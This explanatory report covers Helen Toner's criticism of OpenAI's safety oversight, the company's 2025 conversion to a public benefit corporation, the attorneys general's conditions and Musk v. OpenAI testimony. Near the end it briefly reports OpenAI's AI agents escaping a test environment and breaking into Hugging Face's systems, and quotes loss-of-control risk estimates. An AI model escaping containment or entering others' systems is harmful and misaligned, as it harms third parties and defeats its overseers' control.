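# Helen Toner and OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure

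## What did OpenAI change, and why does Helen Toner's view matter?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. On 28 October 2025 it finished turning that business into a more conventional company, OpenAI Group PBC, whose investors hold stock with no limit on what they can earn. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. People usually call this OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit. OpenAI rejects that description, and it is right in the narrow sense that the nonprofit did not become a business. But the restructuring changed the nonprofit's claim on the profits and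 the duties of the people who run the business.

Helen Toner is an Australian AI policy researcher who sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit from September 2021 to November 2023. She has worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, since its founding in 2019. She became its interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and her staff page, CSET's *Helen Toner*, now lists her as Executive Director. Before CSET, she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment, its chief executive, Sam Altman, praised her "emphasis on safety". On 17 November 2023, she and three other directors voted to remove Altman, saying publicly that he had not been consistently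 candid with the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him, and he returned within days under a deal in which Toner left the board.

Her view matters chiefly because of that vote. Nonprofit control means the nonprofit's legal power over the business, such as choosing its directors or stopping a release, and Toner is one of the few people who have tried to use it against the company's management. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reportedly told her soon afterwards that her vote had violated her duties, although under the nonprofit structure she owed those duties to humanity and not to shareholders. The story is second-hand, but it fits the terms OpenAI published in 2019. Toner is not a neutral witness, since she lost her board seat after the vote. Her fullest public statements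 also date from May and September 2024, before OpenAI had published a detailed plan for the conversion.

### The capped-profit structure of 2019

OpenAI first relied on donations. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash, plus computing credits from cloud companies. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would cost on the order of $10 billion, far more than donors would give, and it created OpenAI LP, a new entity that could take investment.

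OpenAI (2019) described this as a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a ceiling on returns in advance, and anything the business earned above the ceilings belonged to the nonprofit. In the first round the ceiling was 100 times the investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds.

The rules on control mattered as much as the caps. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, whose primary fiduciary obligation (the legal duty to act for someone else's benefit) was to advance OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Their paperwork opened with a large purple box stating this. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and only directors without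 one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on payouts. OpenAI also told investors that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to try.

A director in Toner's position could therefore make a decision that was bad for investors and still be doing her job. OpenAI confirmed this reading in December 2024, when it objected that the structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

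### Three versions of a new structure

News broke in September 2024 that Altman was planning to take control away from the nonprofit board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It would issue ordinary shares and, in OpenAI's words, "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent advisers, then hire staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not say who would elect the PBC's directors. Stockholders normally elect the directors of a Delaware corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would have been one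 stockholder among several.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) withdrew the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Its chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The nonprofit would also have to consent to a change of mission or a sale of the company. The lawyers were answering a 9 April petition from nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, and they rejected as untrue its claim that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. Their answer was fair as a description of the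 May plan, but the petition predated that plan, and its claim is close to what OpenAI had proposed in December.

The rest of the December plan survived, including the PBC, ordinary stock for everyone, and the end of the profit caps. Under Delaware law, as OpenAI told the attorney general, a PBC's directors must balance the public benefit (here, OpenAI's mission), the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the interests of shareholders. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* adds that the board itself decides how to weigh them. This duty to balance is weaker than the duty in the 2019 paperwork, which put the mission first whatever the cost to investors. Critics objected to this change, as Lawfare reported and as Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued. The nonprofit's own directors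 would keep their charitable duty, but they would exercise it mainly by choosing and dismissing the PBC's directors.

OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), announced the finished structure in *Built to benefit everyone* on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board and can replace directors at any time. The *November Update* from the campaign Not For Private Gain adds that someone else can also remove directors, though only the Foundation can appoint them. OpenAI had already promised that its mission would always guide safety decisions, and the attorneys general's conditions also address those decisions.

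At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors rested largely with those same directors. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that oversees safety decisions and can halt a model's release. He attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance" and promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year and remain on the Foundation's. In 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on the same observer terms as Kolter.

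At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at roughly $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. With a minority stake, the Foundation relies on special voting rights to control the company.

| Version | Who chooses the directors of the business | Whose interests come first | Who receives the profits |
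|---|---|---|---|
| Capped-profit structure, 2019 | The nonprofit's board controls the business directly | The mission, even at investors' expense | Investors and employees up to their caps; the nonprofit above them |
| Plan of December 2024 | Not stated; ordinarily the stockholders | No single interest: PBC directors balance mission, affected people and shareholders | All stockholders in proportion, without caps; the nonprofit holds shares |
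| Revision of May 2025 | The nonprofit alone appoints, and can remove | The same balance, under directors whom the nonprofit picks | All stockholders in proportion, without caps; the nonprofit's share still undecided |
| Structure of October 2025 | The Foundation alone appoints; its right to remove is not exclusive | The same balance, except that the mission guides safety decisions | All stockholders in proportion: about 26% Foundation, 27% Microsoft, 47% employees and other investors at closing |

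Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money by the exchange depends on how well OpenAI does. As a simplified example, suppose the caps of investors and employees added up to *C* dollars, and the business eventually paid out *V*. Under the 2019 terms, leaving aside a smaller capped stake that the nonprofit held in its own right, it would receive nothing until payouts passed *C*, and then everything above that, or *V* − *C*. With 26% of ordinary stock, it receives 26% of every dollar paid out, or 0.26*V* in total. The old terms pay more when *V* − *C* is greater than 0.26*V*, which means *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

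The Foundation is therefore better off with stock if OpenAI does moderately well. But if AGI produces wealth on a scale no company has seen, which is the case the profit caps were designed for, the Foundation has given up most of the surplus. A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, returns some of it. The Foundation gets significant additional equity if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If no new shares were issued, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. New share issues could also shrink the Foundation's 26% stake.

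### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI's main argument is that it needs more capital. The 2019 estimate was $10 billion. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman put the figure at "hundreds of billions of dollars" and perhaps eventually trillions. He wrote that OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit their use of it. In a letter to California, OpenAI's lawyers cited competitors' budgets for 2025, up to $65 billion at Meta and $75 billion at Google, and warned that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would end up with companies that have no charitable mission.

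Much of the argument depends on that warning, which assumes that OpenAI must stay at the front of the field to fulfill its mission. The Charter does say that OpenAI must be on the cutting edge to be effective. But in 2019 OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organization, even if its investors got little or nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. By 2025 OpenAI was treating the race as a reason to raise more money.

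OpenAI also said that the old structure deterred investors. Many had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer conventional, easily understood equity, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on prompt changes to the structure. Obsolete put the amount at stake at $26.6 billion and predicted that the investors would accept continued nonprofit control if the caps were removed. Altman also argued that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but made less sense with many strong competitors.

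This is decent evidence that investors disliked the caps, but much weaker evidence that they needed the nonprofit to give up control, as the December plan proposed. OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank still completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring closed, according to The Fletcher School. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock market listing, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

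Finally, OpenAI promised a far richer nonprofit, and measured by estimated assets, it has delivered one. The New York Times obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's findings. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. This increase somewhat overstates its gain, because in exchange it gave up its existing claim on all profits above the caps. The new wealth is also in stock rather than cash. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly one four-thousandth of its year-end assets, though it had held the stock for only two months. Taylor has committed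 it to spending $25 billion, at first on curing diseases and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI, but gave no deadline.

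## What has Toner said about nonprofit control and safety oversight?

Toner has criticized OpenAI's safety oversight in a magazine article, on a podcast, before the US Senate and in a deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. Her main complaint is that Altman did not tell the nonprofit's directors enough for them to make good use of their legal power to control OpenAI. In 2024 she concluded that governments should regulate AI companies rather than leave safety to the companies' own boards. She took no position on the conversion in her 2024 Senate testimony, and press accounts of her deposition don't report one.

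### The first public accounts, May 2024

In an article for The Economist on 26 May 2024, Toner and Tasha McCauley, a tech entrepreneur who had voted with her to remove Altman, argued that without outside regulation, a company's own board and rules cannot reliably withstand profit incentives and protect the public. Both had joined OpenAI's board hoping that the company's structure might become a model for other AI companies. They described Altman's dismissal as an attempt to save that structure, and said his conduct had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and safety procedures. They wanted governments to start building a regulatory framework immediately, but warned that badly designed rules could burden smaller companies.

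OpenAI's history is hard for defenders of self-governance to explain, because the company had unusually strong rules on paper and its board still could not keep its decision in place for a week. However, one company's history is weak evidence about self-governance in general.

Toner gave more detail on the TED AI Show, a podcast, a few days after the article. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. He had also given them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes the company had, which left them unable to judge how well those processes worked.

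Altman said at the AI for Good summit in Geneva that month that he disagreed with her recollection. He said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, using a model that had been available for months, and had discussed its release plans with the board. OpenAI had said earlier in 2024 that it put the startup fund in Altman's name to get started quickly and that the arrangement was temporary.

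Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had joined the board after the crisis, replied in The Economist that they did not accept the former directors' claims. They relied on a review that OpenAI had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that the board had the discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it.

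The review's finding of lost trust is consistent with Toner's account, which weakens this rebuttal. She had said that the directors could no longer rely on what Altman told them, including about safety, not that the board removed him over a dangerous product. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot see how the investigators weighed the evidence.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

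On 17 September 2024 Toner testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that was hearing from AI company insiders. She wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

Toner explained in writing why she thought the guardrails would keep failing. Scientists have no agreed way to measure how capable an AI model is or what risks it poses. Methods for making models safe are also immature, and she called the current ones "bandaids". Companies need billions of dollars for data centers, and they compete for investors, customers and researchers. A company therefore knows very well what a delay will cost but cannot say with any confidence how much safety testing is enough. In some companies, she wrote, the amount of safety work ends up depending on the launch date.

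She did not name OpenAI in that passage, but William Saunders names it in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), published by the news site Tech Policy Press. Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), describes the company setting release dates and telling customers about them before deciding how much safety work to do.

When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Toner what she meant by the fragile guardrails she had written about, her first example was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. She said that in the board's early days, while Microsoft was preparing for the very important launch of GPT-4, it gave the model to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described the same episode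 to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had.

The incident is well supported, but Microsoft broke the rule, so it is good evidence that a safety process can fail when a powerful partner ignores it and weaker evidence about OpenAI's own managers. Toner linked the incident to Altman later in the hearing. Senator Josh Hawley reminded her that she had accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and she answered that the Deployment Safety Board was one of the processes she had in mind.

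Her second example was GPT-4o, a model with a voice assistant that OpenAI launched in May 2024, one day before a Google event that might have overshadowed it. She said people inside the company had raised concerns that OpenAI could not fully carry out the safety commitments it had made. Toner had left the board six months earlier and was relying on public reports. OpenAI told The Washington Post that July that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

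Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 statement to the same subcommittee that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts and puts safety monitoring in place. He asked Toner whether that was accurate in her experience. She said yes, "it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way", but objected that such a description leaves out how much testing is enough, who decides, and what incentives they have. She said a company might involve its safety team from the start of a project, or might hand the team a nearly finished product a couple of weeks before launch and ask it to do what it can. She added that she was describing the industry and not any specific incident at OpenAI.

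This concession narrows her charge considerably. Altman's statement to the Senate could be true and still contain little information about how safe the products were. But the narrower charge is harder to test, because it depends on details of timing and influence that only insiders see.

When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said it depended on how fast the research progressed. She had "serious concerns" if the company's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. She praised the idea behind OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous capabilities, but had doubts about whether OpenAI would follow it, since the company had reportedly reassigned the respected expert it had hired to run the preparedness team.

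Toner proposed six measures, which she called light-touch:

- Developers of high-stakes AI systems should have to disclose information about their training data, safety tests, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents. Lawmakers would then know more of what the companies know.
- The government should pay for research on measuring AI systems and making them safe, through agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
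- Congress should support independent audits, for example by requiring them for some systems and creating a federal authority to license auditors. Companies could show auditors confidential material that they would not publish.
- Employees of AI companies need stronger whistleblower protections. Many worrying practices break no law, Toner told the senators, so an employee who reports one cannot be sure that existing protections apply.
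- Agencies need more technical experts. She thought slow hiring procedures and outdated equipment were obstacles as well as salaries.
- Congress should clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, so that developers and the businesses using their systems have a reason to take care.

Toner also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could introduce as AI advanced. She rejected the industry's argument that the science was too young for regulation. She argued that uncertainty about how to make these systems safe was a poor reason to leave the decisions to companies under pressure to move quickly. She thought people exaggerated the risk of losing to China, saying that China was regulating its own AI companies heavily and that US export controls were limiting its access to chips.

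All six proposals would apply to OpenAI regardless of who owned it. For example, an outside auditor could inspect its models whether a nonprofit or ordinary shareholders chose the directors. In her written testimony, Toner neither mentions the restructuring nor asks Congress to protect nonprofit control.

### Public remarks during the restructuring

Toner kept speaking publicly while OpenAI revised its plans, but in her well-documented statements she did not assess the December 2024 plan, the May 2025 revision or the structure that took effect in October 2025.

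In February 2025, Toner was the guest on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*. Its advertised questions included whether it is useful to vote against a majority when doing so might use up political or social capital. That May, *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, quoted her on a different subject. She had told a House Judiciary hearing that the US government needed more insight into AI development.

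Toner's interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, came out on 5 November 2025, eight days after the restructuring closed. The host, Wiblin, dates the recording to 25 September, before OpenAI had announced the final terms, so Toner could not assess them. When discussing a data center project in the United Arab Emirates that involved OpenAI, she described the country as a hereditary autocracy. Toner (2026) mentioned her years on OpenAI's board when introducing herself in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, given in April 2026 at a hearing about Chinese theft of American technology.

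Toner's view of the conversion is unclear from her 2024 argument that commercial pressure defeats nonprofit boards. Someone who believes this might want to give those boards more power, or might decide that the corporate form matters little without regulation.

### Her deposition in Musk v. OpenAI

Toner's most detailed account of her time on the board came out at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Microsoft, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's mission. According to Quartz (2026), four claims reached trial: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, return profits to the charity and reverse the conversion.

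Musk's lawyers played Toner's video deposition on 6 and 7 May 2026. She testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products (Local News Matters, 2026). According to The Verge's live blog (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She said this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but it convinced her that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". The Verge and Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, connect her remark about being used to this with ChatGPT, while Local News Matters connects it with GPT-4, a later release.

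Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of ChatGPT's launch, supported Toner on this point, testifying that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis has four children with Musk, so she is not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But her account matches what Toner had been saying since 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with Altman's reply that he had discussed release plans with the board.

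On safety, Toner said building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there was no clear-cut way to test them. The Deployment Safety Board's procedures had become "less slapdash" during her time as a director. Then in November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without the safety board's review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in her deposition that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. This is stronger evidence for Toner's case than the Indian release, because it concerns Altman's own conduct and comes from a senior executive who wanted him back after OpenAI's board dismissed him. At the time of her own deposition, Toner still worried about the "fragility" of the Deployment Safety Board, which is separate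 from the Safety and Security Committee.

The court also heard about an AI safety paper that Toner co-wrote in October 2023. The paper mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Altman was concerned about its contents while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and asked to speak with her. According to live coverage by Field and Lopatto (2026), Altman then told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, that another board member had suggested Toner resign. That board member denied saying so.

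Questioning also showed that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, pulled the two men's personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or other investors. During the crisis they discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI. Toner called the merger "an option worth considering" among difficult ones. Murati, despite her own complaints about Altman, said that the board had not followed a process people could trust and that his dismissal had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". These failings help explain why so few employees took the board's side, though they do not make Toner's charges about information false.

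Altman's reported answers to the former directors were general. When Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Toner, Murati and Sutskever, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When a lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. On the for-profit structure, he repeated OpenAI's argument about capital.

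Other witnesses said more about structure than Toner did. McCauley testified that she had joined the board believing that its nonprofit form would help it "resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported. But that depended on management keeping the directors informed, and she came to doubt that the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit business. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, thought the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2025 restructuring without properly assessing what it got in return. When a lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more.

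But the trial was a poor test of the restructuring. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told Musk's lawyers not to go into detail about it and was annoyed when they made it central to the alleged breach. OpenAI then asked to show jurors what the attorneys general had concluded.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor of xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023. On 18 May the nine jurors sided with OpenAI within two hours of starting deliberations, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, leaving the final decision to the judge. It was not a finding that Toner's account was wrong, and none of the four claims was directly about whether Altman had misled his board. Field and Lopatto had already called McCauley's testimony about profit incentives "neither here nor there" in their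 blog on the question of what anyone had promised Musk.

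## Do the attorneys general's conditions meet the weaknesses she described?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring far more closely than the jury in Musk's case did. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to it in return for several commitments. These give the nonprofit a strong legal right to stop a dangerous release, even a very profitable one. They do less to ensure that the nonprofit's directors hear about the danger in time, which was Toner's main complaint, and they set no safety standards of the kind she wanted from governments. This report, not Toner, makes the comparison, based on problems she described in 2024 and in her deposition.

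### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors give up its assets for too little, so state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. California law gives him primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits from other states.

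Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, reached a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Under the MOU (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta relied solely on information and promises from OpenAI, and to that extent the state depended on what the company chose to tell it, as Toner's board had. His agreement not to object was conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts.

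### What OpenAI agreed to

The two states' terms are nearly the same. The most important are:

- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests or any other interest.
- The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit, with "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
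- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- The SSC's chair may not be a PBC director but can attend all of the PBC board's meetings. At least one other Foundation director had to be serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year.
- The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.
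- The Foundation must warn the attorneys general at least 21 days before it agrees to let control of the PBC pass to someone else, to alter the PBC's mission or to give up a material part of its own rights over the PBC.

California can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. Disputes over the MOU go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

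The Foundation's power over the PBC's board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from the ordinary shares in its 26% stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the directors. Only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, change the mission or sell material assets.

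According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove a PBC director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 26%, removing a director it supports would take about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' 74%. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes would be enough, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

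### Commercial pressure

The rule that directors must consider only the mission directly addresses the commercial pressure Toner described. For safety and security, it restores the 2019 principle that the mission comes before investors. Because the rule is part of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, a director who approved a risky release to please investors would be violating the company's founding document.

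But Aguilar and Bracy noted that the certificate does not define "safety and security decisions". Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover other choices where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The contract that sets out the SSC's approval right is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the right extends.

A more basic problem is that directors can use the mission itself as a reason to hurry. A director who accepts OpenAI's argument that it must stay ahead of rivals that have no charitable mission could vote for a rushed release and sincerely say that profit played no part. The rule also doesn't specify how much testing is enough, which Toner thought no company could yet say with confidence.

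The Foundation also has a financial reason to favor speed. Its warrant pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price rises steeply, and Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are OpenAI customers.

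### Dependence on management for information

Under the conditions, the SSC's chair receives everything that the PBC's directors regularly receive, along with any further information they get about safety and security. This is an improvement on Toner's time on the board, when directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But if executives withhold information from the PBC's board, as Toner said Altman had done with hers, the chair will not see it either.

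Another clause could help more. It requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to employees, research and AI models. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The board could use this power to give the SSC full-time investigators who do not depend on Altman's summaries.

There is no sign that the Foundation has asked for staff to oversee the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any Foundation staff dedicated to that work, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grantmaking. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The MOU obliges the PBC to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires, but it does not oblige the Foundation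 to ask for staff. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the deal, therefore goes too far in treating proper staffing of the SSC as a requirement of the MOU.

Directors can also learn about problems from employees, if employees feel free to talk. Toner wanted stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, and the MOU contains none. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, wrote to the SSC and two other oversight bodies. They warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms. The letter gives only their side, but a committee of part-time directors needs safety staff who are willing to raise concerns.

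### The lack of outside rules

The agreements with the attorneys general put some of OpenAI's promises under outside supervision, but they fall well short of the regulation Toner wanted. They cover one company and mostly settle who makes safety decisions, leaving open what counts as safe enough. The 21-day notice applies to corporate changes, so OpenAI does not have to warn California before it releases a dangerous model. The annual report comes closest to the disclosure Toner proposed, but the MOU does not require it to cover safety tests or incidents. No clause requires an outside audit of OpenAI's models.

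California's AI safety law, SB 53, goes further by allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the company's Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while under the newer framework OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". If companies can choose which promises the law enforces, they have a reason to promise less. That supports Toner's case for requirements that lawmakers write.

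### If the SSC wanted to stop a profitable release

Suppose OpenAI has a valuable new model ready, a rival is about to launch its own, and the SSC thinks OpenAI's model is too dangerous to release.

Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board had final authority. The SSC was a committee of that board when it received its current powers in September 2024, so the full board could have overruled it. Investors and managers had no legal right to do so, but they could make a decision very hard to maintain, as Toner's board discovered in 2023.

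**Under the December 2024 plan**, the PBC's managers and board could have released the model over the nonprofit's objections. According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. Even if the PBC had set up its own safety committee, the directors overseeing it would have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

Under the 2025 outcome, the PBC's managers, board and investors have no right to overrule the SSC on safety. The Foundation's board probably has that right, because boards can normally change the powers and membership of their own committees. The MOU requires the Foundation to notify California before any material change to the SSC's authority, but not to get the state's consent. Replacing the committee's members might not require notice. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. These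 nine are the most likely to be under pressure to launch, and they could outvote the other two. They would still have to justify their decision by the mission alone, and either attorney general could take them to court.

However, a lawsuit could easily take longer than a product launch, and the SSC could fail well before that point. Managers might not tell the committee about a danger, or might argue that the decision was not about safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the SSC can then intervene. The committee may therefore have to stop a launch that Altman has already approved. The conditions also do nothing to stop employees from siding with Altman against the directors, as they did in 2023.

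### The first year

The best evidence that the SSC has real power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter. He testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed releases at other times. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. A short delay to a minor product would also be a much easier test than the example above.

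In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain the agents, or had any part in the decisions that led to the break-in. Toner complained about this kind of gap, although here the directors may have known more than the public does.

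Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A director willing to publish this is unlikely to approve releases without asking hard questions. He also wanted the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet judge the SSC that way because so little of its work is public.

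Christiano's appointment hardly changed the overlap between the two boards. After he joined, two of the Foundation's eleven directors served only on the nonprofit's board, up from one of eight at closing. The Foundation had added Vélez and Vince in July, and each sits on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts Christiano as the second nonprofit-only director whom the MOU required, and dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum. The appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition as Jennings's office summarized it. California's wording is less clear, because the MOU refers to "at least one current NFP director" (a nonprofit director), and Christiano was not one when OpenAI signed it. If "current" meant the directors of October 2025, one of them should have left the PBC's board.

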